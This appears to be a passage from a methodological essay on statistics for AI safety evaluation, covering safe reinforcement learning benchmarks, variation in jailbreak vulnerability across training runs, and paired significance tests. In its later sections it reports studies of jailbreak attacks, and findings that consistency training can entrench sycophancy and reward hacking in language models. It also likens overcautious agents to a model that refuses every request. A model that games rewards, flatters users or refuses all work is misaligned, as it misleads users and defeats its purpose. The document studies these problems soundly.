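Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, doubt that rigorous benchmarking is feasible. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small, classic tasks and treated the results as the algorithms' true performance. They then sampled from these results to simulate 1,000 studies for each of several numbers of runs, and checked how often the 95 percent bootstrap intervals missed the true performance. The intervals became reliable at 10, 50 or 100 runs per task, depending on how they weighted the tasks and scaled the scores. They advise against trusting such intervals on general benchmarks with fewer than 100 runs per task. Even reliable intervals can be too wide to separate the algorithms, and finding the best one could take hundreds or thousands of runs per task.

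This is consistent with the figure of eight runs, which came from a power calculation for two methods, one test, a bell-shaped spread and a difference of one and a half standard deviations. Jordan and colleagues wanted intervals for eight algorithms that would all hold at once, so the bootstrap had to estimate very extreme percentiles from a handful of runs. A developer comparing one new safety method with one old one faces the easier problem, unless a small share of runs goes badly wrong. In that case, eight runs may well include none of the bad ones.

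Jordan and colleagues want researchers to rely more on controlled experiments on how an algorithm works, which they call scientific testing. In one example, they asked whether methods that encourage exploration improve an agent's behaviour everywhere or only in the places it visits often. In a small maze where they could calculate the best possible policy, they found that restarting the agent in rarely visited places improved its behaviour over a larger area. In their survey of 144 non-theoretical papers from a major 2022 conference, 91 percent contained benchmark comparisons and 35 percent contained explanatory experiments like this.

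The counterpart in safety would be to test the mechanism by which a method should work, for example by checking whether a model trained on filtered text lacks the knowledge the filter was meant to remove. Such a test can make a claim about the method more plausible, but measuring how far the method lowers the violation rate on average still takes repeated training runs.

Recent papers suggest that practice has improved unevenly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) still describes the algorithms as sensitive to hyperparameters and initialization, and the experiments as brittle. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) reports dispersion across training runs and conditional value at risk, much as Chan and colleagues had proposed. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) uses the stratified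 bootstrap, with 50,000 resamples, and the interquartile mean. But it has only three runs per Atari game, the number at which Agarwal and colleagues had found the intervals too narrow, and resampling cannot make up for having too few runs.

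## How safe reinforcement learning benchmarks treat seeds, cost limits and tail events

In safe reinforcement learning, the agent receives a cost as well as a reward. The cost is positive when the agent does something unsafe, such as hitting an obstacle or breaking a speed limit. The agent should collect as much reward as it can while keeping the cost low. Researchers compare algorithms on shared sets of simulated robot tasks, starting with Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019. Like comparisons of reward, these comparisons suffer from having few training runs, and the cost limit adds other problems.

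### A limit on average cost

The usual formal model is the constrained Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states after each action, a reward function r, a cost function c, a cost limit d, and a discount factor γ below 1 that gives later steps less weight. The goal is the policy that

maximizes E[Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t)] subject to E[Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t)] ≤ d

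where s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t, and E is the average over all the episodes the policy could produce. The rule therefore limits *expected* accumulated cost, and a single episode may go far above d.

Benchmarks usually report the undiscounted sum of costs. This is sensible because, with a typical discount factor γ of 0.99, discounting would make a collision at step 500 count for less than 1 percent as much as one at the start.

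A common cost limit is 25 per episode. If each unsafe step costs 1, an agent can commit 25 violations in every episode and still satisfy the constraint. The same limit is stricter for longer episodes. CRAX, a benchmark from 2026, sets the limit at 25 for episodes of both 200 and 2,000 steps, so the shorter ones allow ten times as much cost per step.

Many algorithms enforce the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. PPO-Lag, for instance, adds this multiplier to the standard algorithm PPO. Since riskier behaviour usually earns more reward, these algorithms tend to finish training with a cost very close to the limit.

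### From a few training runs to ten

Safety Gym had three robots and three tasks. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) expanded it and compared 16 algorithms. Many of the same researchers also built *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), a library of algorithms that they tested on the same family of tasks. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) added drones, robot arms and hazards that chase the robot, and set the cost limit to zero. For *CRAX*, the most recent of these benchmarks, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) moved the whole simulation onto a graphics processor. They finished their main experiments in two weeks and estimate that Safety-Gymnasium would have needed close to a year.

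| Benchmark | Training runs per result | Test episodes | Cost limit | Spread in the result tables or charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 3 or more | 10 | 25 | none |
| OmniSafe | several | 10 | 25 (1 for model-based methods) | standard deviation |
| CRAX | 10 | 128 | 25 | 95 percent confidence interval across training runs |

(An appendix to *CRAX* says that the reported figures come from training episodes, which is hard to reconcile with the 128 test episodes in the main text.)

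Even large disagreements are hard to interpret without error bars. Ji and colleagues compared their version of PPO-Lag with OpenAI's original code on Point Goal, a task in which a simple robot moves to a series of goals while avoiding hazards. The average cost was 1.50 times the limit with the new code and 0.77 times with the old, so only the old version met the limit. With perhaps three training runs each, the difference could be due to the code or to chance.

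An average cost can be within the limit even when some results are much higher. In OmniSafe's results for a task with a simulated car, PPO-Lag had an average cost of 21.72, which passes, with a standard deviation of 32.06. Costs can't be negative, so any ten or more results with those figures must include at least one above 60. The standard deviation also combines variation between test episodes with variation between training runs, so readers can't tell whether every trained agent sometimes has high costs or one agent always does.

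CRAX's confidence intervals describe how precisely ten training runs determine a method's average, which is what a method claim needs. However, the verdict "safe" in its summary depends only on the average itself. If nine trained agents had an average cost of 5 and the tenth had 200, the method's average would be 24.5 and it would pass. A developer who plans to train one agent would want to know that one in ten was dangerous, so the share of training runs that meet the limit would be a useful addition. (The interquartile mean would discard the dangerous run altogether.)

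Tomilin and colleagues also measured how many training runs their comparisons need. They trained eight algorithms 20 times each on the easiest level of eight tasks, and calculated the half-width of the 95 percent confidence interval as a percentage of the average score. Across algorithms and tasks, and across reward and cost, the half-width was about 90 percent with two training runs, 40 percent with three and 22 percent with five. With ten runs, it was about 5 percent on the easiest tasks and about 30 percent on the hardest, where an agent occasionally fails to learn anything useful.

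If 22 percent applied to cost alone, a measured cost of 25 from five training runs would be consistent with a true average from 19.5 to 30.5.

The researchers conclude that more than five training runs add little on most tasks. But much of the steep early narrowing of the confidence interval comes from the usual small-sample formula, which gives a half-width of about 9 standard deviations with two runs, 2.5 with three, 1.2 with five and 0.7 with ten. Going from five runs to ten still narrows the interval by about two fifths, which may be needed to separate two similar methods.

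Results from three training runs can also look more precise than they are. On two tasks, Reacher Reach (moving a robot arm to a target) and Point Push (pushing a block to a goal), the interval from three runs was narrower than the interval from 20 because the first three happened to give similar results.

The P3O algorithm's results on Reacher Reach may be an example of the same problem. In a hyperparameter search, three training runs at its standard settings gave an average reward of 31.4 and a cost of 25.4, which fails. In the main comparison, ten runs with nominally the same settings gave a reward of 98.6 and a cost of 24.6, which passes. Chance may not fully explain the difference, since all five algorithms in the search earned less reward on this task than in the main comparison.

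Unequal tuning also affected the ranking. FOCOPS, an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy, earned the most reward within the cost limit on Point Push. But most of the other algorithms shared settings taken from work on agents without safety constraints. When the researchers lowered one of these settings, the rewards of three of those algorithms rose from 25–34 to 81–82, well above that of FOCOPS, and their costs stayed close to the limit.

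### When meeting the limit shows little

An algorithm that is trained to reach the cost limit of 25, and whose true average is exactly 25, will pass about half the time. On the easiest level of Point Goal in CRAX, PPO-Lag passed with a cost of 24.9 and FOCOPS failed with 25.1. FOCOPS had earned more reward (37.2 against 34.3), so the 0.2 difference in cost decided which counted as better. The confidence intervals on that task were about 5 percent of the average, or a little over 1 point of cost. A fairer test would sort results into three categories: clearly below the limit, clearly above it, and too close to call.

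A cost limit can also be so loose that an agent stays within it without trying. Tomilin and colleagues included ordinary PPO, which ignores cost, to show how an agent behaves with no safety constraint. On the easiest levels of Humanoid Height (moving forward under a low ceiling) and Walker Pathway (walking along a path with hazards), PPO finished with costs of 20.2 and 15.0, below the limit of 25. None of the safe algorithms whose training the researchers tracked ever exceeded the limit on these levels. Meeting the limit there is therefore not evidence that a safety method works, but both tasks count towards each algorithm's percentage of safe results.

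Cost limits that do not bind also affect the ranking. The researchers count a "win" when an algorithm earns the most reward on a task while staying within the limit. Across the three difficulty levels, PPO, which is unconstrained, had two wins, both on tasks where the limit did not bind. That was as many as PPO-Lag and more than each of three other methods that take cost into account. Benchmark designers can fix this with little effort by running the unconstrained algorithm first, then tightening the limit or dropping the task if the algorithm stays within it.

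Other agents meet the cost limit because they hardly do anything. On the hardest level of Spider Lift, a six-legged robot must walk forward while keeping four of its feet off the ground. Five safe algorithms finished with costs between 1.1 and 1.6, far below the limit, but with rewards of 0.0 or 0.1. In their OmniSafe experiments, Ji and colleagues found that some agents had never broken the speed limit in a running task, possibly because they had not yet learned to run, so the researchers used results from three times as much training. These agents resemble a language model that refuses every request, and their costs are hard to interpret without their rewards.

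Dividing an algorithm's cost by a baseline's can also mislead. Zhao and colleagues divide each algorithm's cost by that of TRPO, which ignores safety. They report that most safe algorithms behaved more safely with chasing hazards than with stationary ones, but TRPO's cost rose considerably under the same change. If a safe algorithm's cost went from 20 to 30 while TRPO's went from 50 to 100, the ratio would fall from 0.4 to 0.3 even though the algorithm had become less safe.

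### Violations during training

The final cost leaves out whatever the agent did while it was learning. That may be fine in a simulation, where crashes hurt nobody, but a robot that learns in a real warehouse can hurt people when it crashes during training. Ji and colleagues expect more agents to train in the real world, partly because human behaviour is difficult to simulate.

Agents with the same final cost can have had very different costs during training. In the Safety-Gymnasium experiments, PPO-Lag's cost fluctuated around the limit more than CPO's, and it spent more of training both far above and far below the limit. CPO is an algorithm that tries to keep each update within the constraint. In *GUARD*, two of the methods train without a safety constraint for the first third of training and use the data from this phase to learn to predict cost. That is reasonable in a simulator, but these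 methods would be dangerous to train on a physical robot.

Zhao and colleagues report a "cost rate" alongside the final cost, a term that in this field usually means the average cost per step over the whole of training. Tomilin and colleagues propose a different measure, cumulative violation:

cumulative violation = (1 / (d × T)) × ∫ max(C(t) − d, 0) dt

Here C(t) is the average cost per episode after t steps of training, T is the length of training, and d is the cost limit. A value of 0 means the average cost never exceeded the limit, and 0.5 means the excess, averaged over training, was half the limit. Safe periods can't offset unsafe ones. If the limit is 25, an agent that spends half its training at a cost of 50 and half at zero averages exactly 25, but its cumulative violation is 0.5.

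The researchers calculated this for four safe algorithms on the easiest level of each task. P3O had the highest average learning efficiency, but it had the most cumulative violation on all but one of the tasks where violations occurred. On Humanoid Velocity, where a two-legged robot has to run without breaking a speed limit, P3O's average excess was larger than the limit. All four algorithms met the limit on that task by the end of training, but only FOCOPS stayed within it throughout. FOCOPS had barely learned to move, with a reward of 228 compared with more than 5,000 for unconstrained PPO.

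Cumulative violation still relies on the average cost at each point in training. It can reveal a long unsafe phase, but it may stay at zero when a few terrible episodes occur among many harmless ones.

### Two policies with the same average

Suppose one policy has a cost of 20 in every episode. Another has a cost of 0 in 98 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 1,000 in the other two. Both have an expected cost of 20, so both satisfy a limit of 25.

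A test may not reveal the difference. The chance that 128 test episodes include no disasters is 0.98^128, or about 7.5 percent. With ten episodes, it is 82 percent. The second policy would pass with three disasters in 128 episodes, an average cost of 23.4, but fail with four, an average of 31.3. Overall, it would pass a 128-episode test about three times in four.

Ten training runs with 128 test episodes each would almost certainly reveal the disasters if every run produced the same policy. But the average would be close to 20, and someone who looked only at that number would again miss them.

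Three other kinds of rule treat the two policies differently.

Conditional value at risk, the average of the worst results, can be computed over episodes as well as training runs. Over the worst 5 percent of episodes, the steady policy has an average cost of 20. The other policy has an average cost of 400, because 2 percent of its episodes cost 1,000 and the other 3 percent cost nothing.

A chance constraint limits the probability that an episode's cost exceeds d. For example, it might require that no more than 1 percent of episodes cost more than 25. Only the steady policy satisfies this, but both policies would pass if the limit were 5 percent. A chance constraint also doesn't account for the size of the excess, so an episode that costs 26 counts as much as one that costs 1,000.

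A worst-case constraint, also called an almost-sure constraint, requires the cost to stay within the limit in every episode, except for events of probability zero. A stricter variant applies the limit to each step.

| Rule | Steady policy | Policy with rare disasters |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at most 25 | 20, passes | 20, passes |
| Average of the worst 5 percent of episodes at most 25 | 20, passes | 400, fails |
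| At most 1 percent of episodes above 25 | 0 percent, passes | 2 percent, fails |
| No episode above 25 | 20, passes | 1,000, fails |

These rules take different amounts of evidence to check. An estimate of conditional value at risk for the worst 5 percent uses only about six of 128 test episodes. For the policy with rare disasters, about four in five tests of this size would include one to four disasters, giving estimates between about 160 and 630. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true value of 400 would take about 4,900 episodes. Estimating this policy's ordinary average with the same relative precision takes just as many. Expected cost can be estimated from few episodes only when there are no rare disasters, and a tester can't know that beforehand.

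One can check a chance constraint by counting the episodes whose cost exceeds the limit. Extreme costs don't distort the count, but confirming a low probability requires many episodes. Even if none exceeds the limit, it takes about 300 episodes to show with 95 percent confidence that the probability of exceeding it is at most 1 percent.

A single failed test episode disproves the claim that a policy meets a worst-case constraint, but no number of successful episodes can prove it. The claim needs a mathematical proof, or a mechanism that prevents the cost from exceeding the limit. OmniSafe includes algorithms that end the episode once the cost reaches the limit, which is why some of the costs in its tables are exactly 25.00. Outside a simulator, this works only if stopping is safe, which it may not be for a drone in flight or a car on a motorway.

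GUARD's cost limit of zero is effectively a worst-case constraint, because costs are never negative and their average can be zero only if practically every episode has zero cost. Zhao and colleagues found that violations were hard to eliminate with CPO and the methods with Lagrange multipliers, even under this limit.

An algorithm's intended guarantee is not good evidence of safety either. Sauté, which lets the agent observe how much of its cost allowance remains, was introduced as almost surely safe. In CRAX, a version of it kept even its average cost within the limit in only a quarter of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty level. On the easiest level of Point Goal, its cost was 94. One setting largely determined whether it ignored the limit or became so cautious that it earned little or no reward on two of the three tasks in the search over settings.

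### The case for expected cost

Expected cost is still the most common rule in the field, and there are good reasons for its popularity. Tomilin and colleagues tested no other rule, which they list as a limitation of their work.

Many harms, such as wear on a machine or minor damage to goods, add up across episodes. If the cost represents a harm of this kind, the total cost over 10,000 episodes will be about 200,000 with either policy, and an operator has little reason to prefer one. The steady policy isn't obviously safer, either, since it does some damage in every episode while the other does none in 98 percent of them.

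When a disaster is worse than many small harms combined, a designer can give it a higher cost. If each disaster in the example had a cost of 100,000 instead of 1,000, the expected cost would be 2,000 and the policy would clearly fail. The fault in the example may therefore lie in the cost function. But someone has to decide in advance how many scratches are as bad as a death. A higher cost also doesn't make the disaster more likely to appear in a test.

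Expected cost is also convenient for training because it has the same mathematical form as expected reward. Algorithms can learn to predict and reduce it with the methods they already use for reward. Conditional value at risk gives them less data to learn from, because it averages only the worst episodes.

A strict worst-case rule may leave no useful policy. Tomilin and colleagues point out that a self-driving car has imperfect sensors and can't predict every pedestrian, so perfect safety may be unattainable in some situations, whereas no error is acceptable in controlling a nuclear reactor. They trained PPO-Lag with cost limits of 15, 25 and 35, and its cost adjusted to each limit. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward considerably more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it.

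A benchmark can keep expected cost as its training target and also report the cost of the worst test episode, the share of episodes above the limit and the average cost of the worst 5 percent. This would require no further training, because the data already include the cost of every test episode. With 128 episodes these figures would be rough, but they would often be enough to distinguish a policy whose cost is 20 in every episode from one whose cost is occasionally 1,000.

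## How much safety behaviour varies between training runs of a language model

Repeating a training run takes far more computation for a language model than for a simulated robot. Chang and colleagues cite a project that pretrained ten models with 7 billion weights each, using about 15,000 processor-hours per model, and the models behind commercial chatbots are much larger. Researchers studying how much safety varies between runs have therefore used small models or repeated only the later stages of training, which take less computation.

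### Pretraining again on the same data

Chang and colleagues asked whether a second pretraining run on the same data, followed by the same safety training, would produce a model vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. They used DataDecide, a public collection of models pretrained on 25 data recipes, each consisting of a body of text and the choices about how to filter and mix it. For each recipe, they took three models with 1 billion weights whose pretraining differed only in the seed. They then made two versions of each base model by applying the same safety post-training with the examples in a different order, for a total of 150 models.

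Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and a grader model labelled every answer as a refusal or not. A model's vulnerability to a prompt is the share of its answers to that prompt that were not refusals. For every pair of models, the researchers calculated the correlation between their vulnerabilities across the prompts. They corrected for the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt, which would otherwise keep the correlation below 1 even for two identical models.

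| What the two models share | Average correlation | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| The pretraining run, but not the post-training seed | 0.984 | 0.982 to 0.985 |
| The data recipe, but not the pretraining run | 0.811 | 0.804 to 0.817 |
| Neither the data recipe nor the pretraining run | 0.779 | 0.766 to 0.788 |

Repeating pretraining on the same data has a much larger effect on which jailbreaks work than repeating post-training. Changing the data as well makes little further difference. The correlations followed this order for all 25 recipes. The grader was inaccurate, putting average vulnerability at 53 percent when an audit of its labels suggested 28 percent. But when two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand, models from the same pretraining run again agreed more closely than models from different runs.

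Fixing the seed does not make a run repeatable. The researchers pretrained one of the models two more times from its original seed, with the same starting weights and the same text order, but small unpredictable differences in the processors' calculations still made the runs diverge. Models post-trained from these same-seed runs correlated at 0.844, much closer to the 0.814 for different seeds on that recipe than to the 0.985 for a shared run. A developer who trains models with an old and a new method from the same seed therefore shouldn't expect this to cancel out the variation between runs, whereas sharing environment seeds between two reinforcement learning agents does cancel some of it.

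### How often a model breaks

Two models can break on different prompts and still have the same violation rate. Chang and colleagues therefore also looked at each model's average vulnerability over all the jailbreak prompts, and divided its variance across the 150 models into three parts:

- 49 percent came from the data recipe (interval 12 to 70 percent);
- 32 percent came from the pretraining run (16 to 59 percent);
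- 19 percent came from the post-training seed (11 to 37 percent).

The data substantially affects how often a model breaks but hardly affects which prompts break it. By the central estimates, about half of the variance comes from differences between runs that a developer would normally treat as interchangeable, though the intervals are wide.

A single model's average vulnerability typically lay 3.44 percentage points from its recipe's average. The recipes' averages had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so the error from measuring a recipe with one model was about as large as the variation between recipes. When the researchers compared two recipes using one model from each, 23.4 percent of the comparisons ranked the recipes in the opposite order from comparisons using all six models per recipe. Using three base models per recipe, with one post-training run each, would reduce the error to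 1.99 points.

### Old attacks and the retrained control

Attacks collected on an older model tend to make its successor look safer than it is. To test how well attacks transfer to a retrained model, Chang and colleagues took, for each model, the 10 percent of prompts that broke it most often, 322 in all. They chose these prompts using half of the model's answers and scored the model on the other half, so that prompts chosen by luck would not inflate its score. A model from another pretraining run of the same recipe complied with these prompts about 7 percent less often. A model from the same pretraining run with a new post-training seed complied 0.6 percent less often.

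The 7 percent is a relative figure. If the old model complies with its worst prompts 80 percent of the time, a copy retrained with the same method would comply about 74 percent of the time. The copy has weak spots of its own that the collected attacks don't target, so it isn't safer overall.

More prompts or more runs of the new method would not remove this bias. As a control, the developer can train another model with the old method and a new seed, then test it on the existing attacks. Only improvement beyond the control's is evidence for the new method. Developing new attacks against both models with equal effort also removes the bias.

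Whether the control is worth running depends on the size of the reported gain and on which stage of training changed. Retraining could explain only a small part of a fall from 80 violations to 50, which is 38 percent, but it could explain much of a 10 percent fall. In this experiment, the bias was negligible when the old and new models shared a pretraining run and differed only in post-training. The bias could exceed 7 percent for attacks tailored to one model, since the researchers used public prompts that nobody had developed against any of the 150 models.

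Rankings of attacks vary just as much between training runs. The same one of 91 attack templates was the most successful against both models in 67 percent of pairs that differed in post-training seed, but in only 27 percent of pairs from different pretraining runs. A developer who hardens a new model against the attack that worked best on its predecessor may therefore be defending against an attack that is no longer the most successful.

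### Repeating the later stages

Researchers can repeat fine-tuning more often because it takes little compute. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on two sets of ordinary questions and answers. They used five training seeds for each combination of model and dataset, saved the model after each of five passes through the data, and tested it on 440 unsafe requests. Fine-tuning made the models comply more often in every case, so the direction of the effect did not depend on the seed.

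Five runs of the smaller model scored between 0.73 and 0.82 after four passes. The gap probably includes some noise from sampling the answers as well as differences between seeds. A spread that wide could easily have hidden a smaller effect. The smaller model was more harmful on average at temperature 0.7 than at zero, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with one run might have concluded the opposite.

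The spread was larger still in a study of consistency training, which teaches a model to give similar outputs when, for example, someone rephrases a question. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) first trained open models to misbehave in one of four ways, such as agreeing with users' mistakes (sycophancy) or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored (reward hacking). They then measured how consistency training changed this behaviour. One method reduced reward hacking by 27.7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 28.6 points, but made it worse in about a fifth of the runs. The standard deviation exceeded the average effect in all 20 combinations of misbehaviour and method for which they tabulate both figures.

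Some of this spread comes from differences between base models rather than between training seeds. Each figure pools about 25 results, from five base models with five seeds each, and base models can respond very differently. Consistency training increased sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in Llama 3.1 8B, but barely changed it in the version that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. There can also be an average effect even when the spread is larger than the average. If the 25 results were independent, the standard error of the 27.7-point reduction would be only 5.7 points. The method claim could therefore be true even though a developer who applied the method once could not count on an improvement.

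Three runs per method can be enough to show a difference when the effect is large. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker model and a defender model against each other. The paper compares three runs of this method with three runs of an earlier one, MAGIC, including the published MAGIC run, on a model with 7 billion weights. Attacks from a set of 2,000 jailbreak prompts succeeded 19.8, 21.2 and 18.1 percent of the time against the MAGIC models, and 6.8, 6.2 and 7.6 percent of the time against the DACE models. The averages differ by 12.8 points, and the standard deviations are 1.55 points for MAGIC and 0.70 for DACE. The standard error of the difference is therefore about 1 point, and the 95 percent interval, allowing for the small number of runs, is roughly 9.5 to 16 points.

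Most other results in the paper come from single runs, including the test of which components matter. Retraining MAGIC's defender on stored attacks lowered the attack success rate by 2.0 points. Giving the attacker a grid of strategies lowered it by another 2.8, and rewarding the attacker for covering the whole grid lowered it by 8.2. With standard deviations like those above, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 1 to 2.2 points. Chance could plausibly explain the 2.0-point drop, and perhaps the 2.8-point drop, but is unlikely to explain the 8.2-point drop.

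Repeated training doesn't protect against a biased grader. The model that graded these tests had also supplied the reward when Yu and colleagues trained their defender. With GPT-4o as the grader, the attacks succeeded 26.2 percent of the time against MAGIC and 25.7 percent of the time against DACE, which shrank the gap on this benchmark from 13 points to 0.5. With a third model as the grader, the gap was 21 points. DACE did better than MAGIC on nearly all the other attack benchmarks with both GPT-4o and the third model, but the size of its advantage depends far more on the grader than on the training seed.

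Other papers test for significance only across prompts. *SHARD* (Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned seven models on rewritten versions of their own answers, to make them more helpful without making them less safe. Its significance tests compare results across three equal splits of the data and across individual prompts. Such tests can show that a result would probably hold for similar prompts, but not that a second fine-tuning run would reproduce it. Helpfulness rose significantly in five of the seven models, and in the best case the grader preferred the new model's answer 89.7 percent of the time and the original's 9.1 percent. Gains of that kind in five different models are unlikely to be due to lucky seeds, which gives some reassurance that another run would also produce gains.

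### The variance of a difference

Suppose a developer trains R models with each of two methods, tests all of them on the same n prompts and collects k answers per prompt from each model. Four kinds of chance affect the measured difference between the methods:

- Some runs produce safer models than others. If the true violation rate has a standard deviation of σ_run between runs, an average over R runs has a variance of σ_run²/R. Variances add when one independent quantity is subtracted from another, so the difference gets 2σ_run²/R.
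- The chosen prompts may happen to favour one method. If the gap between the two methods' chances of a violation has a standard deviation of σ_prompt from prompt to prompt, this adds σ_prompt²/n.
- A run may be unusually weak on particular prompts, which is what the correlation of 0.811 reflects. This adds 2σ_mix²/(Rn).
- Each answer is a random draw. If σ_answer² is the average variance of a single answer, this adds 2σ_answer²/(Rnk).

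Altogether,

variance of the difference = 2σ_run²/R + σ_prompt²/n + 2σ_mix²/(Rn) + 2σ_answer²/(Rnk)

(If the two methods have different variances, each doubled variance becomes the sum of the two methods' variances.) The first term contains neither n nor k, so a larger test does not reduce it.

The developer who announced a fall from 8 to 5 percent had one run per method, 1,000 prompts and one answer to each. If the true rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the first term is 2 × 2² = 8, which alone gives a standard error of √8, or about 2.8 points. The other terms alone would give 1.1 points if each model were tested on a separate set of 1,000 prompts, and using the same prompts for both normally lowers this. The total standard error is about 3.0 points at most.

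The reported improvement of 3 points is about one standard error, so two models trained with the same method would differ by at least that much about three times in ten.

Five runs per method would reduce the standard error to about 1.3 points, counting only variation between runs. If the average gap were still 3 points, the 95 percent interval would run from about 0.1 to 5.9 points. Noise from the prompts and answers could widen the interval enough to include zero.

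The standard deviation of 2 points is an assumption. Measured values differ widely:

| Standard deviation between runs | 1 run per method | 3 runs | 5 runs | 8 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 points (DACE models) | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 points (the example) | 2.8 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 3.4 points (Chang and colleagues) | 4.9 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 |

Each entry is the standard error of the difference, in points, counting only variation between runs. A gap of 3 points would be convincing after one run per method if the standard deviation were 0.7, the smallest estimate, but unconvincing even after five if it were 3.4, the largest. However, the 0.7 comes from only three runs, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 4.4 points. The 3.4 comes from models that a grader judged to have complied with about half of the jailbreaks, so it may be too high for models that rarely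 behave unsafely.

### Cheaper substitutes for full reruns

The most common way to save compute is to repeat only the post-training, from the same base model. This is the right experiment for a claim about that particular base model. For example, a company that has pretrained one model and wants to know which safety training suits it doesn't need to pretrain another.

For a claim about base models in general, varying only the post-training seed gives too small a spread. If the variance shares that Chang and colleagues estimated apply to the 3.44 points, the standard deviation between post-training seeds of one base model is only about 2.1 points. Three post-training runs on one base model would leave an error of about 3.0 points in the estimate of the recipe's average, and more runs on that model could not reduce the error below 2.7 points. Using three base models with one post-training run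 each would reduce it to 1.99 points for the same amount of post-training. Researchers who don't need to change the pretraining can get several base models free from public collections such as DataDecide.

Another option is to repeat the whole procedure with smaller models, which may give a rough idea of how much runs differ. Runs seem to differ in which jailbreaks work at several model sizes. At 150 million, 300 million and 1 billion weights, jailbreak results correlated at 0.98 or above between models from the same pretraining run, and at 0.77 to 0.81 between models from different runs of the same recipe.

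Smaller models can be a risky guide to whether a method works on larger ones. Among models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, Africa and Mani found that consistency training reduced reward hacking in 58 percent of runs. At 70 billion parameters, it increased reward hacking in all ten runs, by 23 points on average. These ten runs used only two base models, with one seed each, and the researchers call the results exploratory. Still, a developer who had tested the method only on the smaller models could have wrongly expected it to reduce reward hacking in the larger ones.

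Neighbouring checkpoints, saved a little apart near the end of one training run, take almost no extra compute to produce. But they share nearly all of their training, and the experiments with repeated seeds suggest that models break on the same prompts because they share a run. Differences between checkpoints can also reflect a trend rather than chance. In the fine-tuning experiments by Fraser and colleagues, for example, harmfulness either rose or stayed level from one pass through the data to the next.

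A better version of this idea is to branch a run before its end. Chang and colleagues describe work by Lu and colleagues (2026) on branches of one pretraining run that differed only in the last 1 percent of their text. The branches refused similarly after supervised fine-tuning, but differently after the same full post-training. Branching can therefore reveal some of the variation between runs with little extra compute. Because these branches share the other 99 percent of pretraining, they can't show how much variation arises there, so their spread is best treated as a minimum for the variation between full runs.

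### From small models to frontier models

Chang and colleagues know of no earlier study that repeated pretraining on the same data, applied the same safety training and compared which jailbreaks worked. Their largest models have 1 billion weights, and they left out the reinforcement learning stages of the post-training procedure they followed. The most capable models have far more weights and much longer safety training, often with reinforcement learning.

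Longer safety training might make different runs behave almost the same. Reinforcement learning might make them differ more, because each model then learns partly from its own outputs, as agents in simulated environments do. Experiments on small models trained without reinforcement learning can't show whether the variation between runs would grow or shrink.

The figures in percentage points don't apply to models that rarely violate either. A standard deviation of 3.4 points can't be applied to a model that violates on 1 percent of prompts, since its rate can't fall by more than 1 point. But even a standard deviation of 0.5 points would matter at that level, because one run could easily violate twice as often as another.

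## Testing whether the violation rate fell

A company choosing which of two finished checkpoints to release needs only a checkpoint claim. The developer's counts, 80 violations for one checkpoint and 50 for the other on the same 1,000 prompts, are some evidence for such a claim.

The simplest comparison in Miller's guide divides the difference between the two violation rates by its standard error. The old model's rate is 8 percent, with a standard error of 0.86 percentage points, and the new model's is 5 percent, with a standard error of 0.69. The standard error of the difference is therefore √(0.86² + 0.69²), or 1.10 points. The 3-point difference is 2.7 times its standard error, which gives a P value of about 0.006 and a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.8 to 5.2 points. Chance variation in the prompts and answers would rarely produce a gap this large between two equally safe checkpoints.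 However, the result supports only a claim about these two checkpoints, because two training runs of the same method could easily differ this much.

Checking whether two error bars overlap is a poor substitute for this calculation. The 95 percent intervals for the two models, 6.3 to 9.7 percent and 3.6 to 6.4 percent, overlap slightly even though the difference is clearly significant. Shorter bars can mislead in the opposite direction, by not overlapping when the difference isn't significant. The computer scientist Ian Arawjo points out in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that AI companies often draw bars of one standard error, which contain the true value only about 68 percent of the time.

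### Comparing the models prompt by prompt

The standard error of 1.10 points would be right if each model had answered its own set of 1,000 prompts. Since both answered the same ones, Miller recommends subtracting the results prompt by prompt. The difference d is 1 if only the old model violated, −1 if only the new one did, and 0 otherwise. Then

standard error = √(variance of d / n)

The more the two models' violations fall on the same prompts, the smaller this standard error becomes.

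McNemar's test uses only the prompts on which the models differ. If the models were equally safe, each of these prompts would be equally likely to count against either one, like a coin toss, and the P value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared methods for small tests in simulations and recommends the "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the exact split observed. For the developer's totals, it gives:

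| Prompts that broke both models | Only the old model | Only the new model | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 76 | 46 | 0.007 |
| 20 | 60 | 30 | 0.0015 |
| 40 | 40 | 10 | below 0.0001 |

If the models' violations were unrelated, about four prompts would cause violations in both models. Anthropic found correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models' scores on individual questions in popular benchmarks. With correlations of that size, about 22 to 45 prompts here would cause violations in both. Readers can't work out this overlap from the totals, so developers should publish it or, better, the result for every prompt.

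### Prompts outside the test

These standard errors treat the 1,000 prompts as a random sample from a larger population. They are too large for a claim about those prompts alone. If each model always gave the same answer to a given prompt, such a claim would need no P value, because 80 is more than 50.

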